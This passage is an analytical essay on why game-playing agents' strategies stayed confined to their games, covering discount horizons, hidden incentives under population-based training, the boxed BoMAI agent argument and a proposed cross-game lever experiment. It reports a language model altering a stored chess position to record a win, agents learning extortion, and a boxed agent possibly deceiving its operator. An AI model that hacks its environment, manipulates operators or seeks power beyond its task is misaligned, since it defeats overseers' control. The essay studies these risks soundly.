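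Berner and colleagues express OpenAI Five's discount factor, γ, as a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which later rewards shrink at each step and T is the 0.133 seconds between the agent's decisions. They raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 840 during training. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but they count less the further away they are. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts for about 4 per cent of its full value.

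When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, and the gains continued up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. This supports the idea that agents learn to bring about later results only if training gives them credit for those results. Credit always stopped at the end of a game, though, so the experiment does not show what would happen if it continued into the next game.

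### Training that reaches past its stated horizon

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two kinds of episode. An episode in the everyday sense is the period over which designers count rewards, while the "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively pushes a model to do well. The two periods are not always the same.

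Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of this difference. An agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whenever an agent defects, it gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. Always cooperating therefore averages 0, and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so only the immediate reward should count and the agent should defect. Each step is in effect a separate episode, and cooperating influences a later one.

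Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive did not exist. In this test, the incentive to cooperate is always present, but it stayed hidden with ordinary learning algorithms, which almost never learned to cooperate.

The result changed when the researchers kept the reward and γ the same but added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Agents trained this way often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. A learner that has been cooperating benefits from its own earlier choices, so it tends to score higher than one that has been defecting, and it gets copied.

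Krueger and colleagues found a second cause besides selection over a longer period. They also tested Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. A Q-learner often repeats its last choice, so much of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated. This makes cooperating look better than it is as a one-off choice. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, without any selection between learners.

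The effect largely disappeared when the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a different learner received the benefit of each choice. Cooperation fell to nearly its usual level, although it still reached 20 per cent in one setting with a small population. The same remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training led recommendation programs to change their users' interests faster.

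These results require that something carry over from one step to the next, as the previous choice does here, and that the learning process respond to the connection. Hide-and-seek largely lacked both conditions, since the arena was reset after every game and Baker and colleagues did not need population-based training. Engineers on the Dota project carried out a form of selection by keeping changes that made the agent stronger and undoing others, but each match still started from scratch.

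In all three projects, what the opponents had learned did carry over from one game to the next. Hiders would benefit if they could keep seekers from learning to use ramps, but no single game's reward reflects that benefit.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) describes a training method that does give credit for such effects. It treats each game as one step of a longer game, in which an agent chooses the policy it will play next and receives the reward from playing it. In a typical schedule for this kind of training, described in *Leading the Pack* (2023), the opponent learns after every game, while the agent trying to influence it remembers the earlier games and updates its own policy only after a whole series.

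The method worked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) recounts that the agent earned more against every opponent tested than it would have through mutual cooperation. It rediscovered extortion, a strategy that makes it worthwhile for the opponent to give in while keeping the larger share of the gains. Two agents trained this way settled into a pattern close to tit for tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does.

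If training also credited a hider's actions with rewards from later games, we might expect hiders to manipulate what the seekers learn. They would still have to do it by moving boxes and ramps, because the change would give them a reason to influence later games but no new way to reach the computer that runs them.

### A formal argument about an isolated agent

Cohen and colleagues try to prove that an agent has no reason to seek power in the outside world if it is credited only with rewards from the current episode. Their hypothetical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent earns nothing for any remaining steps.

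BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode is over. By then, the episode's rewards are settled, so gaining power outside the room cannot increase them. BoMAI might still deceive or threaten the operator inside the room to get a better reward. The hiders fit this pattern well, since they took control only of objects that could affect the current game.

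BoMAI has to learn where its reward comes from, and its experience may not settle the question. If its reward has always been the number the operator typed, the reward could just as well be whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If BoMAI adopted the second theory, it might try to trick the operator into doing something after leaving that would cause the memory to change.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI prefer theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to

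βˡ

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts with 10⁻²⁰ times the weight of an otherwise equal rival. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so BoMAI should come to favour the theory in which outside events do not affect its reward.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- BoMAI considers a range of possible worlds that includes the true one. This makes the algorithm far too demanding to run.
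- Any sufficiently accurate theory that gives BoMAI a reason to influence outside events needs more memory than the true one. The researchers support this with the observation that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but they do not prove it.
- No information leaves the room during an episode, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

Under these assumptions, BoMAI eventually settles permanently on theories that give it no reason to influence the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The theorem does not establish how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early that an open door means no more reward, but their argument for this is informal. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also stresses that the agent has to believe outside power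 is useless, and that it is not enough for this to be true.

The argument supports the idea that limited credit kept the hiders' strategies inside the game, but it doesn't apply to them directly. BoMAI is defined as a planner that maximises the current episode's reward, while the hiders were networks trained by trial and error. Krueger and colleagues show that training can produce agents that act for later rewards even when the stated objective ignores those rewards. So we would have to check how a real agent was trained before treating it like BoMAI.

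### Exits that engineers closed

The researchers also changed the games when agents left the intended area. Hiders fled across the open floor until the researchers added walls or a 10-point penalty for leaving, enough to cancel out ten steps of successful hiding.

Corrections like these affect which strategies we see. When an engineer notices an unwanted trick, changes the rules and retrains the agents, the trick is missing from the final version. A limit can also change what else agents learn. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar played worse when they let it act faster, possibly because it learned more about controlling its units precisely and less about varied strategies.

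If we removed the walls and penalties from hide-and-seek, hiders would probably run away again, but only onto more simulated floor. The engineers' corrections help to explain why strategies stayed inside the arena, but they have little to do with why the strategies stayed inside the program. Engineers can also fix only the exploits they know about. They left box surfing in place, and Baker and colleagues suggest future research on how to create environments without such unwanted behaviour.

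### Skills that were hard to reuse

A hider that could build forts anywhere, for any purpose, would be more likely to use barriers to gain control in a new setting. Baker and colleagues tested how much of the agents' learning carried over to other tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For every task except counting, they replaced the network's final layers and trained it further. For the counting task, they froze the policy and trained only a small added network to read its memory.

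They compared these agents with two others. One started with random settings, and the other had first trained alone with a reward for curiosity.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls and recall how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
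| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as a random start, but slightly slower |

The last result is the most surprising. Agents that had practised building forts over hundreds of millions of games learned to build a shelter no faster than agents that had never moved a box. The tasks differ, since forts protect hiders from seekers while the new task rewards agents for blocking lines of sight to a cylinder, but a general ability to build enclosures should still have helped.

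Baker and colleagues believe that the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". They suggest that the three better results came from reusing features, such as ways of recognising or remembering objects, and that the other two tasks would have needed the reuse of whole skills. For example, the part of the network that closes a wall may also depend on where teammates are and how much preparation time is left, so the skill may no longer work in a task without teammates or preparation time.

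Comparing agents from different stages of training gives similar results. Agents from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better on lock and return than agents from the first, and memory seemed to improve throughout. But on the two building tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. First-stage agents were also extremely good at object counting, an ability that later agents lost.

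The agents coped better with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. Without further training, their reward fell only gradually with four to six hiders instead of at most three, or with three or four ramps instead of two. It fell even more slowly when the researchers added boxes. The hiders could therefore defend themselves in somewhat unfamiliar arenas, although their results were probably a little better because the arenas were also unfamiliar to the seekers.

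There is less evidence on whether the other agents' skills carry over. AlphaStar's official matches took place on four maps it had already trained on. Blizzard had changed the map selection shortly before, and the researchers avoided the new maps instead of retraining the agent. OpenAI Five adapted fairly smoothly when updates changed Dota 2's rules, but it did so through further training in the same game.

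If these agents' skills had been easier to reuse, a former hider would probably start building barriers quickly in a new world, even for a different reward. The language models trained through self-play in *SPIRAL* carried some reasoning habits over from games to mathematics, but they already had broad abilities before they played. Even with reusable skills, the hiders could not have left the simulator without commands for doing so.

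### Narrow aims or narrow means

The strategies may have stayed inside the games because the agents' aims were narrow, or because only their means were. If a hider's policy aimed only at staying out of sight in the current game, it would not have used wider opportunities. But if only its means were narrow, the policy would have used outside power or influenced later games had it been able to. "Aim" here means the results that a policy's behaviour tends towards, and does not imply a conscious goal.

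Limited credit gives us reason to expect narrow aims, and limited commands, observations and reusable skills give us reason to expect narrow means. Penalties can affect both because they change what is worth doing, while walls only change what is possible. Since all of these limits were in place together, we cannot tell from watching the agents play whether narrow aims or narrow means kept their strategies inside the games. Even within a game, Berner and colleagues found it hard to tell whether an agent planned to attack a tower or just happened to be doing as much damage as it could.

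The exploits show that the agents' aims did not include playing as the designers intended. When training came across an unintended trick that worked, agents used it. Krueger and colleagues describe the general problem as a difference between ends and means, since a reward specifies what should happen but allows many ways to achieve it. The exploits cannot show whether the agents' aims went beyond the game, because every exploit brought its reward within the episode.

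The chess study shows that an agent may break out of a game without any wider aim. A model that altered the stored position needed no aim beyond getting the computer to record a win in that game. The model could reach the computer that held the position before the game ended, so the isolation that Cohen and colleagues require was missing. Narrow aims therefore offer little protection when an agent can take powerful actions within the episode. The study is weaker evidence of what the hiders would have done, since language models also learn from human writing.

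A good experiment for separating the two readings would offer hiders something useful only in the next game. A button that changes the current score would not help, because hiders would press it whether their aims were narrow or wide.

Suppose hiders play in an arena where they can lock the ramp only by pulling a lever, which makes them lose five points. When a green lamp is on, the lever locks the ramp immediately. When a red lamp is on, it locks the ramp at the start of the next game, which has the same hiders and seekers. The hiders would learn to use the lever in the green games, which would confirm that they could. The red games would then show whether they also used it for a benefit in the next game.

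Hiders might ignore the lever in red games just because the connection between games is too hard to learn. To check this, the researchers could train a second group in the same arena but add up its rewards over two games at a time. If this group pulled the lever in red games and the ordinary group did not, both would have had the same means, so the difference would lie in what training had led them to aim for. A third group could play under the ordinary rules, except that each red-lamp pull would benefit different hiders. If this group pulled the lever as often as the ordinary group, the pulls would probably be a habit carried over from the green games.

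Judging by the ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' test, the ordinary group would probably stop pulling the lever in red games, which would support the view that the hiders' aims were confined to the game. If the ordinary group kept pulling it while the third group stopped, the hiders' aims would extend beyond the game even though their reward did not.
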